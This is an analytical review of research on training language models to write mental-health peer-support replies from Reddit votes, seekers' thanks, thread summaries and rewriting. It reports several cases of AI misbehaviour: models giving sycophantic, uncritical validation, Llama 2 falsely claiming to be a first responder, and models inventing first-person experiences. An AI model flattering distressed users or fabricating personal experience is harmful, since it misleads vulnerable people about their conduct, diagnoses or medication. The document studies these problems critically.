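| Analytical style | −3.3 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 |

Of the twelve measures in the full comparison, six moved further from the community's average in the second round, four moved closer and two hardly changed. The more striking gap already existed after training on votes alone, when LLUMI wrote far more formally than either the forum or GPT-5-nano, and with less of the storytelling that makes forum replies recognisable. A model trained on a forum's favourite comments may therefore not sound like the forum.

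None of the twelve measures covers endorsement. If community replies lost because they were curt or careless, LLUMI may have learned mainly to write at length in the second round. If some lost because they questioned the seeker, it may also have learned to stop questioning seekers. The raters' reasons would settle this, but the survey collected only numbers.

The benefit of the second round was small. LLUMI's rating rose from 4.36 to 4.41 for empathy and from 3.98 to 4.06 for connection. GPT-5-nano had no further training, yet its ratings rose by about as much, from 4.27 to 4.34 and from 3.87 to 3.97, so a different set of posts and raters could explain both changes. LLUMI improved more clearly in practical guidance, from 4.04 to 4.24, while GPT-5-nano's rating fell slightly. Longer replies may have helped, since Kaveladze found that length best predicted how raters judged replies on two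 anxiety forums.

### A test on counselling questions

To see whether LLUMI's skills carried over to questions from outside Reddit's support forums, Kim and colleagues used 100 examples from a benchmark that Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CounselBench*. The benchmark's creators worked with 100 mental-health professionals, and *CounselBench* includes 2,000 expert evaluations of answers. LLUMI's answers went to GPT-4.1 for scoring instead, and the scores for the other models came from the original paper:

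| Model | Overall | Empathy | Specificity | Unrequested medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLUMI | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 4.57 | 4.82 | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.89 | 4.80 | 4.88 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 5.00 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 0.01 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that a model with 7 billion parameters scored in the same range as much larger ones. That is fair, though all four models are close to the top of the scale. They give too little attention to the last column, which shows that LLUMI offered unrequested medical advice in about one answer in ten, the highest rate of the four. People on forums often tell each other what to take or stop taking, and a model trained on their replies may pick up the habit, but we can't tell whether LLUMI did without a score for untrained Mistral.

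Scores from a language model should also be discounted somewhat. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four language models with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The models systematically gave higher ratings than the experts. Their ratings were reliable for guidance and information, less precise for empathy, and sometimes unreliable for safety.

### The model that revises a person's draft

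LLUMI's second model takes a post and a draft comment, and returns a more supportive version of the comment. Kim and colleagues trained it without using votes. They picked up to three random comments from each post with more than ten comments, asked GPT-5-nano to improve them, and used the revisions as training targets. In use, the model also receives revised comments from similar posts as examples.

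GPT-5-nano was instructed to sound like a genuine Reddit user, validate the poster's feelings and keep any useful information. It was also told not to suggest a hotline or other crisis resource. This avoids the stock paragraph that many readers skip, but it's a serious omission on r/SuicideWatch. A team that deploys such a model would need to supply crisis information some other way.

Raters preferred LLUMI's revision to the original comment in 173 of 211 comparisons (82%), and GPT-5-nano's in 182 of 213 (85%). They were less sure that the revisions preserved the original. LLUMI's revisions averaged 2.89 out of 5 for consistency with the original's content and 2.67 for consistency with its voice and style, both below the midpoint. GPT-5-nano's averaged 3.10 and 2.71. Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that their model preserves meaning about as well as GPT-5-nano does, but GPT-5-nano's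 scores weren't high either.

Revision also roughly tripled the length of a comment, from 33 words to 112. A volunteer who drafts "You humiliated her. Apologise, then talk about the bills" might get back three warm sentences about how exhausting the flatmate sounds, which only suggest an apology or leave it out. An automatic check on the training data found few revisions that contradicted the original comment, but a revision can omit the volunteer's disagreement without contradicting the comment.

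### The case for votes

Kim and colleagues give reasonable arguments for using votes, beyond the cost of expert labels. Voters know the community and are reacting to a real post. They argue that r/SuicideWatch is a good place to use votes because its strong moderation and norms of empathy make them a meaningful, if imperfect, guide to what members find supportive. For a charity that has little money and must keep messages private, a small model trained on votes may be more realistic than one trained on expert labels.

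They acknowledge that votes may reflect writing style, social bias and local norms, as well as visibility and the tastes of bystanders. They warn that in a community that rewards harmful behaviour, the same method could train a model to reproduce it. Their study measured raters' impressions of the replies and did not follow people in distress to see whether they felt better later. They recommend using votes as guidance alongside human evaluation, expert review and moderation, and keeping a person in charge of what gets posted.

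Downvotes may be less useful than upvotes for selecting replies. A high score at least shows that several readers liked a comment, but a low one can mean that it was cruel, off topic, or correct but unwelcome. Chandra and colleagues tried using downvoted comments as rejected replies but gave up because the votes often reflected engagement more than relevance.

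## Selecting by thanks, summaries and rewriting

Votes mostly reflect what bystanders liked. The person who asked for help sometimes leaves better evidence, such as a response that begins "thank you, I needed that", and some researchers have used these responses to choose training examples. Others instead have a language model merge a whole thread into one answer, or train a model to improve replies that people have drafted. Builders using any of these methods should check what happens to replies that are fair but unlikely to please, such as "The bills are her fault. Shaming her in front of her friends was yours".

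### A label built from thanks and votes

RedditESS, the dataset that Alghamdi and colleagues built, covers Reddit communities for anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), stress and general mental health. They kept a post only if the seeker had edited it and answered some of the comments, because an edit suggested that the seeker was still thinking about the discussion. This left 59,666 comments on 1,689 posts. Seekers had answered 8,503 of these comments directly, and the researchers labelled each of those "effective" or not. An effective comment had to pass at least two of three tests:

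| Test | A comment passes if... | Comments that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks to the thread | The seeker speaks well of the support in an edit or a comment under their own post | 5,102 (60%) |
| Votes | It has at least one upvote besides the automatic one, and readers neither disliked it nor split over it | 7,147 (84%) |
| Answer to this comment | The seeker's answer contains a word of thanks, and software rates its tone as strongly positive | 3,927 (46%) |
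| **Label: effective** | It passes at least two of the tests above | 5,718 (67%) |

A comment can be labelled effective without pleasing the seeker in particular. At least 1,791 of the effective comments (31%) received no reply that counted as grateful. They qualified through votes and a general thank-you to everyone.

Suppose two people answer the seeker who called a flatmate a leech. One writes, "You did nothing wrong, get her out of there", and the seeker answers, "Thank you so much, this made my day!" The other writes the reply about the bills and the shaming, and the seeker answers, "Ouch. Fair enough, I'll say sorry." Both comments get a few upvotes. If the seeker later adds "Thanks everyone, you've been lovely" to the post, both comments count as effective. Otherwise, only the first one counts, the one that took the seeker's side.

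The seeker accepted the criticism and meant to act on it, but the reply contains no thanks. Adding thanks might not be enough, because the software must also rate the reply above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for positive feeling, and a reply that starts with "Ouch" probably won't score that high. The high threshold is useful because it excludes sarcasm ("thanks, that's really useful"), but it also excludes replies from people who have just heard something true and unwelcome.

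Edits have a similar problem. The first test scores an edit that only continues the story as 0, so a thread fails if the seeker writes, "Update: I apologised and we've agreed a date for the bills". Such an update may be the most useful thing a seeker can write, because it reports what happened after the conversation. On average, seekers answered a comment within a day and a half, but edited their posts to acknowledge support almost eleven days after posting. An edit therefore has a better chance of showing whether a comment helped than an answer, which mostly reflects how the comment felt to read.

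In some clear cases, comments in the dataset were labeled effective because they joined in with a seeker's bleak venting, which matched "what the poster wanted to hear". For example, a seeker might write, "Nothing ever works out for people like me", and thank the person who answers, "Same here, it never does." This reply endorses the seeker's self-critical description, but people also find comfort in shared misery and thank others for it. However, some BlueBoard members thanked others for changing their minds, so people don't only thank those who agree with them.

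Confident wording also seems to help. Alghamdi and colleagues ran the comments through a program that counts types of words. Effective comments were more positive and more confident in tone, but scored lower on the program's measure of authenticity. "Get her out of there" sounds more confident than "hard to say without hearing her side", but the second answer is more honest from someone who has read only one post.

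The share of effective comments also varies between communities, from 72% for anxiety and 70% for depression to 58% for PTSD and 33% for stress, though the stress figure is based on only 118 comments. People on a PTSD forum may get worse replies, or they may answer the replies they get in a less cheerful tone. Either way, a builder who pools the communities and keeps only the effective comments will lose a larger share of the comments from the PTSD forum than from the anxiety or depression forums.

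Most of these faults are easy to reduce. A builder can store the results of the three tests separately and expand the list of grateful words to include "fair enough", "you're right" and "I hadn't thought of that", which seekers often write after someone disagrees with them. It is also worth reading a few hundred updates by hand, since few seekers report an outcome and the threads of those who do are valuable.

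### Why the rejected replies are often good ones

Three annotators with relevant expertise read 564 of the comments, four from each of 141 posts, and judged whether each was supportive. The published counts give the following picture:

| | Annotators: supportive | Annotators: not supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Label: effective | 267 | 15 |
| Label: not effective | 205 | 77 |

The annotators agreed with 94.7% of the positive labels but only 27.3% of the negative ones, since most comments with a negative label looked supportive to them. They also sometimes disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.42). Alghamdi and colleagues say they made the label strict on purpose, so that few poor comments would pass as effective.

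Strictness does little harm in supervised fine-tuning, because the model is trained only on comments labelled positive and the builder just loses some good ones. Preference pairs also use the comments labelled negative. If a builder paired one comment of each kind at random, then by the annotators' judgements both would be supportive in about 69% of pairs, and only 26% would have a supportive reply preferred over an unsupportive one.

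When both replies in a pair are supportive, DPO trains the model on whatever else differs between them, which might be how cheerful the seeker sounded afterwards or whether the reply criticised the seeker.

A rejected reply doesn't have to be bad, only worse than the chosen one. Alghamdi and colleagues report that annotators usually ranked the effective comments first or second out of the four under a post. This would answer the objection if it tested the automatic label, but it doesn't seem to. The label marked 282 comments as effective, while the comparison includes between 395 and 492, depending on the annotator. The researchers therefore seem to have compared each annotator's rankings with the same annotator's judgements, which shows only that people rank highly the comments they consider supportive.

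### A minus sign that punishes careful disagreement

The researchers didn't take their DPO pairs straight from the labels. They first trained a classifier to predict the label from the post and comment, so that they could also score comments the seeker had never answered. It was right 76% of the time, which is a modest result, because a program that always answered "effective" would be right about 67% of the time. They then sampled about 33,000 comments and gave each a score made of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

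```
score = probability that the comment is effective
      + probability that its wording is positive
      + its rank by likes among the comments on that post
```

The researchers multiplied a comment's score by −1 if readers had disliked it or were divided over it. They then used the highest-scoring comments as the chosen replies and the lowest-scoring ones as the rejected replies. At this stage, a comment's own cheerfulness affects its score directly, while the seeker's thanks affect it only through the classifier's prediction.

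Multiplying by −1 also has an effect that the researchers may not have intended. In this example, the replies and the numbers are invented:

| Reply to the flatmate post | Effective | Positive wording | Likes | Sum | Readers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You did nothing wrong, get her out of there." | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | Approved | 2.4 |
| "You're as bad as she is." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Disliked it | −0.4 |
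| "I'd be worn out too. Saying it in front of her friends was cruel, though." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Split | −1.8 |

The kind disagreement ranks last, below the insult. Among comments that divide readers, those that score better on the other measures rank lower, so the most careful ones are the most likely to become rejected replies. A builder could avoid this by subtracting a fixed penalty, which still discourages disagreement somewhat, or by leaving controversial comments out of the pairs, which gives the model no training signal about disagreement.

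### What the trained model gained

Alghamdi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 using SFT and then DPO. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model's replies 71.6% of the time. This is a clear improvement, although the researchers don't report how many comparisons they made.

The reason annotators preferred the trained model to the original is less clear. They had complained that the original rambled and put emojis in replies to serious posts. Comments in the dataset average 76 words, so the trained model may have won partly because it wrote more plainly. The annotators didn't compare the trained model with forum comments or check whether it agreed with seekers more readily.

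Before any training, the annotators had compared human comments on the same 141 posts with replies from three models (Gemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo), judging which gave more effective support. They preferred the human comments for 49 posts and the models' replies for 21, rated them equal for 34, and couldn't agree on the other 37. Llama 2's sympathetic replies sometimes included false claims about itself, such as being a first responder.

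OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then sorted the support by type. Human comments contained less validation and empathy than the models' replies, and more affirmation and advice. Nobody checked how accurate the sorting was, but the crowdworkers who rated LLUMI also found community comments less empathic. (Unlike the annotators here, they preferred the models' replies overall, but they were judging newer models and weren't specialists.)

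This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that forum replies would teach a model to validate everything, but it applies only to feelings. In the scheme that GPT-4 Turbo used, validation covers emotions, while affirmation is grouped with feedback and other help in judging oneself. "You handled that really well" is presumably an affirmation, and if the person handled it badly, it is also uncritical validation. So people on Reddit may have validated feelings less than the models did but endorsed conduct more. Counting how often each kind of affirmation fits the facts would settle this, but that requires the coding scheme for self-descriptions rather than a list of support types.

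### Merging a thread into one reply

For COPES, the dataset of 4,455 posts from Chandra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 read the comments on each post and combined their best advice into one reply, so the method doesn't depend on finding a single good comment. The model was instructed to be empathetic, use only suggestions from the comments, avoid "therapy speak" and never reveal that it was summarising. It could present a commenter's experience as its own, with phrases such as "I've found that..."

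For the seeker who slept through a birthday dinner, the result might be: "I missed a big family do last year and felt awful for weeks. One dinner isn't everything, though. Have you asked your sister how she took it?" This is better than any of the three comments in the thread because it combines the shared experience that got 14 points with the gentle disagreement that got only 3. The method therefore makes use of a reply that selection by votes would mostly have wasted.

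Some disagreement never reaches GPT-4.1, because Chandra and colleagues first removed comments that Reddit had hidden or marked as controversial. They also required a score of at least 1, a mild limit that still excludes comments readers voted down.

Merging the comments may remove more. In the flatmate thread, perhaps three people tell the seeker to throw her out and one says to apologise. A single coherent reply has to choose between these or blend them, and a model trained on it can't learn from it that the commenters disagreed. GPT-4.1 also had to look for ideas the seeker could act on, such as "apologise to her". A comment like "that was cruel" doesn't qualify, so criticism probably remains mostly as suggestions, without the reasons behind them.

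If human comments contain less validation than models' replies, a summariser told to be empathetic could also add validation that the commenters left out. Chandra and colleagues didn't compare the summaries with the original comments. A builder could do so by coding a hundred summaries and the comments behind them, and should before describing the finished model as aligned with a community.

### Eleven ways to write a bad reply

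The team had first tried to make the rejected replies by summarising downvoted comments, but gave that up because low scores were a poor guide to relevance. The negative labels in RedditESS also suggest that good replies are much easier to find on a support forum than reliably bad ones.

GPT-4.1 therefore wrote all the rejected replies from scratch. For each post it chose one of eleven harmful strategies, whichever would be least helpful there. It then wrote about 250 words containing at least three useless suggestions and checked that the result didn't resemble any real comment. Six of the strategies look a little like something a decent person might write:

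| Harmful strategy | What it involves | A fair reply that resembles it (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional invalidation | Dismissing feelings or judging them wrong | "I get why you're angry. It doesn't excuse what you said." |
| Social undermining | Criticising or obstructing the seeker's efforts to cope | "Shaming her in front of her friends was yours." |
| Moralising | Treating the seeker's feelings or situation as morally wrong | "That was a cruel thing to say to anyone." |
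| Unsolicited advice | Advising without regard to the seeker's needs or feelings | "Apologise, then talk about the bills." |
| Self-focus | Turning the conversation to the replier's own experience | "I have been there too." |
| Misguided positivity | Offering cheerful reassurance that ignores the distress | "One missed dinner isn't everything." |

The other five are bossiness, suggesting that the seeker can't cope, spiritual platitudes, making light of the problem, and stereotyping.

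Emotional invalidation is defined in terms of feelings, so it doesn't include fair disagreement. Social undermining is much less clearly distinct from fair disagreement. The example given to GPT-4.1 is "This is your fault. You should've known better", which is a judgement about responsibility, and such judgements are sometimes correct. Moralising covers the seeker's situation as well as their feelings, so it might also include an honest remark about how they behaved.

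The rejected replies don't directly include fair disagreement, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to make them illogical and unhelpful. But if many rejected replies blame the seeker and hardly any of the chosen replies they are paired with do, a model could learn that telling someone they were at fault is always wrong. Chandra and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4.1 used each strategy, so the size of this risk is unknown. It would be greater if a builder used the list to filter real comments, because a classifier could easily label "shaming her was yours" as undermining and remove it.

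A more serious gap in the list is that it omits replies that agree too readily. Its strategies produce replies that are too harsh, too bossy, too cheerful or too self-absorbed, but none produces "you did nothing wrong" in answer to someone who plainly did something wrong. Training on these pairs therefore discourages dismissive replies but not flattering ones.

A builder who already has a model writing the rejected replies can easily add a twelfth strategy, which is to endorse whatever the seeker claims, even where the facts in the post contradict it. The chosen reply in those pairs would need to disagree kindly. The merged comments may not contain any disagreement, in which case somebody would have to write or find some.

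### What training on COPES changed

Chandra and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen 3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B and MediPhi, which Microsoft had adapted to medical text. Their main measure, strategy alignment, compares a model's advice with the community's:

1. Another language model extracts each separate recommendation from the reply, such as "keep a journal of what sets off the panic". It takes recommendations only from statements, so questions don't count.
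2. Software looks for up to ten similar posts from the same group of subreddits.
3. A recommendation is aligned if it closely matches one in the chosen replies to those posts.

The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

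Qwen's and Gemma's scores rose by more than half, but even the best result was only 0.50. MediPhi's small gains weren't statistically significant. The comparison may also slightly overstate how well the trained models did, because the researchers appear to have searched all the posts for similar ones, including those used in training. A model could therefore get credit for repeating advice it had already seen.

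DPO added almost nothing. One likely reason is that the rejected replies were deliberately illogical, so a model could tell them from sensible ones by crude signs, and the updates weaken once it can do that. Rejected replies that were nearly good enough would probably teach a model more. In a separate comparison of topics, all three models' replies had less in common with the chosen replies after DPO than before any training. The largest drop was 32.5%, for Gemma's replies to posts about trauma and abuse. Chandra and colleagues describe a drift towards general supportive themes.

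A high score also shows only that a model gives the same advice as the community. Qwen's alignment rose more than fourfold on compulsive disorders, a group of four subreddits that includes r/OCD, though the researchers set this figure aside as an outlier. Some of the advice on r/OCD strengthens fears, and a model scores as well for repeating it as for telling someone to resist a compulsion.

### More practical advice, except after trauma

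Before training, Qwen and Gemma mostly recommended ways to soothe oneself or see the situation differently. Self-soothing, which the researchers call emotion-focused coping, appeared in an average of 35.3% of Qwen's responses and up to 55.1% of Gemma's. Training on COPES moved the models towards problem-focused coping, or practical steps to change the situation, such as emailing a professor to ask for an extension. Chandra and colleagues write in the paper's summary that training heavily favoured such advice "while suppressing emotion-focused strategies".

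In their results for posts about trauma and abuse, emotion-focused advice was the most common kind from all three models after training. This doesn't contradict the summary, because the summary describes an overall change across five groups of subreddits, and trauma is only one of them. Within that group, emotion-focused advice rose after SFT by 2.8% for Qwen and 15.1% for MediPhi, and fell by 20.8% for Gemma.

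Emotion-focused advice could still rank first for Gemma despite its fall. If it started near 55% and lost about 21 percentage points, it would still make up around 34%, which can easily be the largest share among four categories. It isn't clear from the paper whether these changes are in percentage points. Problem-focused advice came second for all three models. "Suppressing" is too strong a word for trauma posts, because two of the models offered more soothing there than before. That seems sensible, since a person describing past abuse may have no situation left to change.

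The overall shift agrees with RedditESS, which found that people give more advice than models do. But some of the shift must come from the instructions given to GPT-4.1, which wrote the replies that these models learned from and was told to concentrate on ideas people could act on. The shift is therefore not enough to show that forum data themselves make a model more practical and less soothing. A builder could measure the effect of the instructions by repeating the summaries without them.

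The shift doesn't show whether the models became more likely to believe the user, since "give her a month's notice" and "apologise before you bring up the bills" are both problem-focused. The researchers also used only software to score the replies, and they warn that a better score isn't evidence that a model is safe or helpful.

### PARTNER: learning to put the warmth back

Rewriting is the oldest of these approaches. In 2021, Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER to make TalkLife replies more empathic. They started from DialoGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. Current models write far more fluently, but the method used to make PARTNER's training pairs is still useful.

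To learn rewriting, a model needs pairs of replies, one cold and one warm, that are otherwise alike. No such collection existed, and paying clinicians to write one would have been expensive. The researchers worked backwards from warm replies:

1. They took a TalkLife reply and scored each sentence with EPITOME's empathy classifier.
2. They deleted a sentence that scored at least 2, which left a colder version of the same reply.
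3. They trained the model to produce the missing sentence from the post and the colder reply.

For example, "This must be terrifying. Try lying down for ten minutes" would become "Try lying down for ten minutes", and the model would learn to restore the first sentence. Peer supporters wrote every word of the target, so the model learned empathy from the forum's best sentences rather than from an outsider's idea of it.

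The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the choices that earn a high reward more likely. PARTNER looked at two sentences at a time and could insert a new one, replace an old one or stop. With the weights the researchers settled on, the reward was:

```
reward = 1.0 × gain in empathy score
       + 10 × fluency
       + 0.1 × how well the new sentence fits the others
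       + 0.1 × how specific the reply is to the post
```

PARTNER raised a reply's empathy score by an average of 1.64 out of 6, compared with 1.21 for the best rival system and 0.75 for training on the deleted sentences alone. These figures overstate the improvement, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result. Six graduate students in clinical psychology also judged PARTNER's rewrites more empathic than those of the rival systems, but they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training to PARTNER's about 80% to 90% of the time.

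The reward does not measure whether a sentence is true. In one published example, a seeker complains of ignoring friends' praise, taking any criticism personally and being "so paranoid". The original reply was "I understand completely. I feel the same way." PARTNER added a sentence before it about how hard it is to be "with such people" when they treat you like that. The added sentence blames the friends, who had at worst said something negative now and then, although the seeker had blamed their own reactions.

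The model turned the seeker's self-critical description into one that clears the seeker of fault, and offered it as understanding. This isn't quite endorsement, since the seeker never accused anyone. The example shows how a reward for warmth can produce an unfair account of people who aren't there to answer, though one example can't show how often this happened.

### HAILEY: a trial with 300 peer supporters

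A year later the team turned PARTNER into a writing assistant called HAILEY and tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 300 TalkLife users between April and September 2021. After a short lesson on empathy, each participant replied to ten real posts on a separate site. The researchers excluded posts about suicide and self-harm. A randomly chosen group could also ask HAILEY for suggestions, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and could accept, edit or ignore them.

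| | With HAILEY | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 161 |
| Average empathy score, out of 6 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| ...among those who found writing hard | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| ...among everyone else | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Share of comparisons in which other TalkLife users found the reply more empathic | 46.9% | 37.4% |

In the remaining 15.7% of comparisons, the raters saw no difference. The average score rose by only 0.29 points on a scale of 6, although this is an increase of 19.6%. HAILEY was most helpful to people who struggled to write, and brought them almost level with everyone else.

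The replies that the same posts had originally received on TalkLife averaged 1.11. Participants without HAILEY averaged 0.37 higher, a larger difference than HAILEY made. Some of that gap must come from who volunteered, because people who join a study about supporting others probably care about it more than most. The empathy lesson they had just read may also have helped. A charity with little money could try the lesson before building a model.

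The trial measured how much empathy the replies expressed. The seekers who wrote the posts never saw the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have felt better understood. Sharma and colleagues left the seekers out for ethical reasons and cite research that links expressed empathy with good results in therapy. They didn't measure whether the suggestions made people writing replies more or less willing to question a seeker's account.

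One participant complained that PARTNER's suggestions kept implying that they had "been through the same thing". PARTNER had learned from peer supporters, many of whom had been through the same thing as the people they were helping. An advantage of keeping a person in charge of the reply is that they can delete a false "I know how this feels" before posting, which nobody can do when a model answers users directly.

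The deletion method could also train a model to suggest ways to question a seeker's account. A builder could collect forum replies that sympathise with a seeker who is justifying their own behaviour and then question or dispute the account. The builder would delete the sentence that questions or disputes it and train a model to restore that sentence. If a volunteer drafted "I'd be worn out too", the model might then suggest adding "How did she look when you said it?" Finding enough of these replies would take time, and a clinician should check them before they are used.

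## What models learn about answering self-descriptions

A peer supporter who writes "you did the right thing" may have read the seeker's earlier posts or lived through something similar. The training example leaves out this background, so a model can learn the reply without learning when it applies. The harm depends on what the seeker was claiming. Besides criticising or justifying themselves, seekers diagnose themselves and announce plans, and each of these needs a different kind of care.

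### Four posts and the replies a forum would favour

The posts and replies below are invented. The replies fit the rules and habits of the forums described earlier, but nobody has measured how common such replies are.

| Kind of self-description | Post | Reply that forum norms favour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical | "I screamed at my son over a spilled drink. I'm a terrible mother." | "You're not. A terrible mother wouldn't be losing sleep over it." |
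| Self-justifying | "Mum's angry that I didn't visit her in hospital. I owe her nothing." | "You don't owe anyone your energy. Good for you for setting a boundary." |
| Self-diagnosis | "I lose my keys daily and can't finish a book. I've definitely got ADHD." | "That was me before my diagnosis. Welcome to the club!" |
| Stated plan | "I feel fine now, so I'm coming off my antidepressant on Friday." | "You know your own body. Proud of you for taking back control." |

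The reply to the mother is usually right, since one outburst doesn't make anyone a terrible parent. But its argument is that guilt proves decency, and that works for everyone who feels guilty, including a mother who screams every night or has started hitting her son. A model that sees this argument in hundreds of examples can learn to produce it whenever a post expresses guilt. The mother who hits her son needs something closer to "I'm glad you wrote this down. You and your son both need help with it, starting today." (On r/OCD, even accurate reassurance can do harm.)

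Whether the reply about the hospital visit is right depends on what the seeker's mother did. If she beat the seeker for years, staying away may be wise, and many relatives have probably already told the seeker otherwise. The subreddits that Chandra and colleagues used include r/emotionalabuse and r/survivorsofabuse, where members have good reason to believe accounts of abuse. A model trained on their replies can learn to take the user's side against a relative, even when the relative did something as minor as forgetting a birthday.

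The invented reply also never mentions the mother. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a model set up to side with users in a quarrel mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often than a model that took sides less readily.

Norms on self-diagnosis vary. The rules of r/depression forbid members from diagnosing each other, while members of r/OCD usually confirmed that a symptom was OCD. Who replies matters as much as the rules. Someone whose forgetfulness turned out to be poor sleep has little reason to stay on an ADHD forum, so most of the answers come from people who do have ADHD. Even if every reply is sincere, together they make the diagnosis look more likely than it is. A model that copies them learns to confirm a condition from two symptoms, which is a serious mistake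 if the symptoms started last month with a new medicine. Because ADHD begins in childhood, a better reply would be "It must be a relief to have a possible explanation. Were you like this as a child?"

When a seeker states a plan, the reply can still change the outcome. Forums are strict about the most dangerous plans. r/depression forbids members to validate self-destructive intent. It also forbids arguments for or against treatments, so if a seeker feels fine and plans to stop an antidepressant on Friday, its moderators might remove both a cheerful reply and a warning. In a looser community, respect for other people's choices encourages the cheerful reply. But the seeker may feel fine because the drug is working, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A good reply would share the seeker's pleasure at feeling better and urge them to ring their doctor or pharmacist before Friday.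 Other plans, such as telling a friend about the depression, deserve simple approval.

People sometimes question a plan that an assistant accepts. In an example from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a longboarder who had nearly been hit by a car wanted to become more fearless. A person replied that the fear was a valuable friend, while OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence.

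### One habit behind opposite answers

The forum tells the mother that she is wrong about herself and tells the person who skipped the hospital visit that they are right. Both get the more comforting answer, so a model could produce both replies by learning a single rule. The table compares that rule with two others:

| Rule the model has learned | Blames themselves, facts minor | Blames themselves, facts serious | Defends themselves, facts in their favour | Defends themselves, facts against them |
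|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Comfort the user | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Go by the facts | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

When decent people are too hard on themselves, or mistreated people say that they were mistreated, the rules "comfort the person" and "go by the facts" lead to the same answer. A support forum probably has many posts of both kinds. Replies to these posts fit either rule, so training on them can't teach a model which rule the peer supporters were following. Comforting is probably the easier rule to learn, because it requires only guessing which answer the user would like, while going by the facts requires weighing what happened.

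The two rules lead to different replies only when a post includes serious facts that support the writer's guilt, or facts that undermine the writer's defence. Members of a forum that forbids debate are least likely to reply to these posts. A builder could therefore collect a million replies and still have few from which a model could learn the difference.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern in assistants. A user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that they did nothing wrong and did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's words but presumably tells them what they hoped to hear. The researchers call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Older tests of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, check whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the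 capital of France. Those tests would not count this reply as sycophantic, because it disagrees with what the user said.

The researchers are guessing at what the user wants, and they can be wrong. Someone who confesses to a stranger may want the confession taken seriously. Comforting someone doesn't always require disagreeing with them either, since some people seeking support on Reddit thanked those who joined in their gloom.

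### Shared-experience replies from a model

When a peer supporter writes, "I came off mine in March and felt dreadful for a month", the seeker gets sympathy and a small piece of evidence that stopping can go badly. If a model writes the same sentence, the evidence is made up. This matters most when the seeker may act on the story. From a model, "I had exactly this, and it was ADHD" makes the diagnosis look more likely, although no such person exists.

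A model can also endorse what the seeker did by inventing a similar experience. The reply "I cut my mum off too and never looked back" implies that the missed hospital visit was acceptable, without discussing it, and a user may find an experience harder to argue with than an opinion.

Models can also pick up this habit in ways other than training on a forum. Llama 2 made false claims, such as being a first responder or a "black man", before Alghamdi and colleagues trained it on any of their data. Their annotators also found models claiming to have "been there too" and thought this could sound insincere.

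The prompt may have encouraged this, because it introduced each text as a Reddit post and asked for a supportive comment. Llama 2 may have been imitating a Reddit commenter. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would make such claims in its ordinary role as an assistant. Llama 2 had also learned from a great deal of other text before the experiment, some of which may well have come from forums.

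Chandra and colleagues also made invented experience more likely by letting GPT-4.1 present commenters' experiences as its own. A merged first-person reply can combine three people's lives into a life that nobody has lived. When they tested their trained models, the prompt again allowed human-like language and asked for a reply written as if directly to the post.

None of their three measures counts invented experiences. They acknowledge that their main measure, which matches pieces of advice, can miss support that people give by telling a story.

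### The case that forum data teaches uncritical validation

Votes by bystanders and rules against debate both give some reason to expect that training on forum data makes a model accept what users say about themselves. The history of dialogue models gives a third reason.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied how people and models respond to offensive comments on Reddit. People agreed with offensive comments more often than with harmless ones, and models trained on Reddit conversations learned to do the same. One of these models was DialoGPT, the starting point for PARTNER.

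A likely reason is that many people who object to an offensive comment scroll past it, while people who like it reply. The same could happen when a seeker writes "I did nothing wrong". Readers who doubt the story may decide it isn't their place to say so, and the model would then learn only from people who believed it.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from Reddit when to agree, but weaker evidence about current support models. The offensive comments came from general discussion, not from people in distress describing themselves. DialoGPT also had little training beyond imitating conversations, whereas developers now train assistants in several further stages that could weaken or strengthen the habit of agreeing.

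### How assistants compare with human answers

The two best-known comparisons found less uncritical validation in human replies than in models' replies. If human replies were its source, we would expect them to contain at least as much. Both comparisons come from the same group at Stanford and use the same 3,027 questions, in which people ask for advice about troubles such as relationships, exhaustion and loneliness.

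For *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called ELEPHANT and applied it to eight models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user or expresses empathy | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Offers only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

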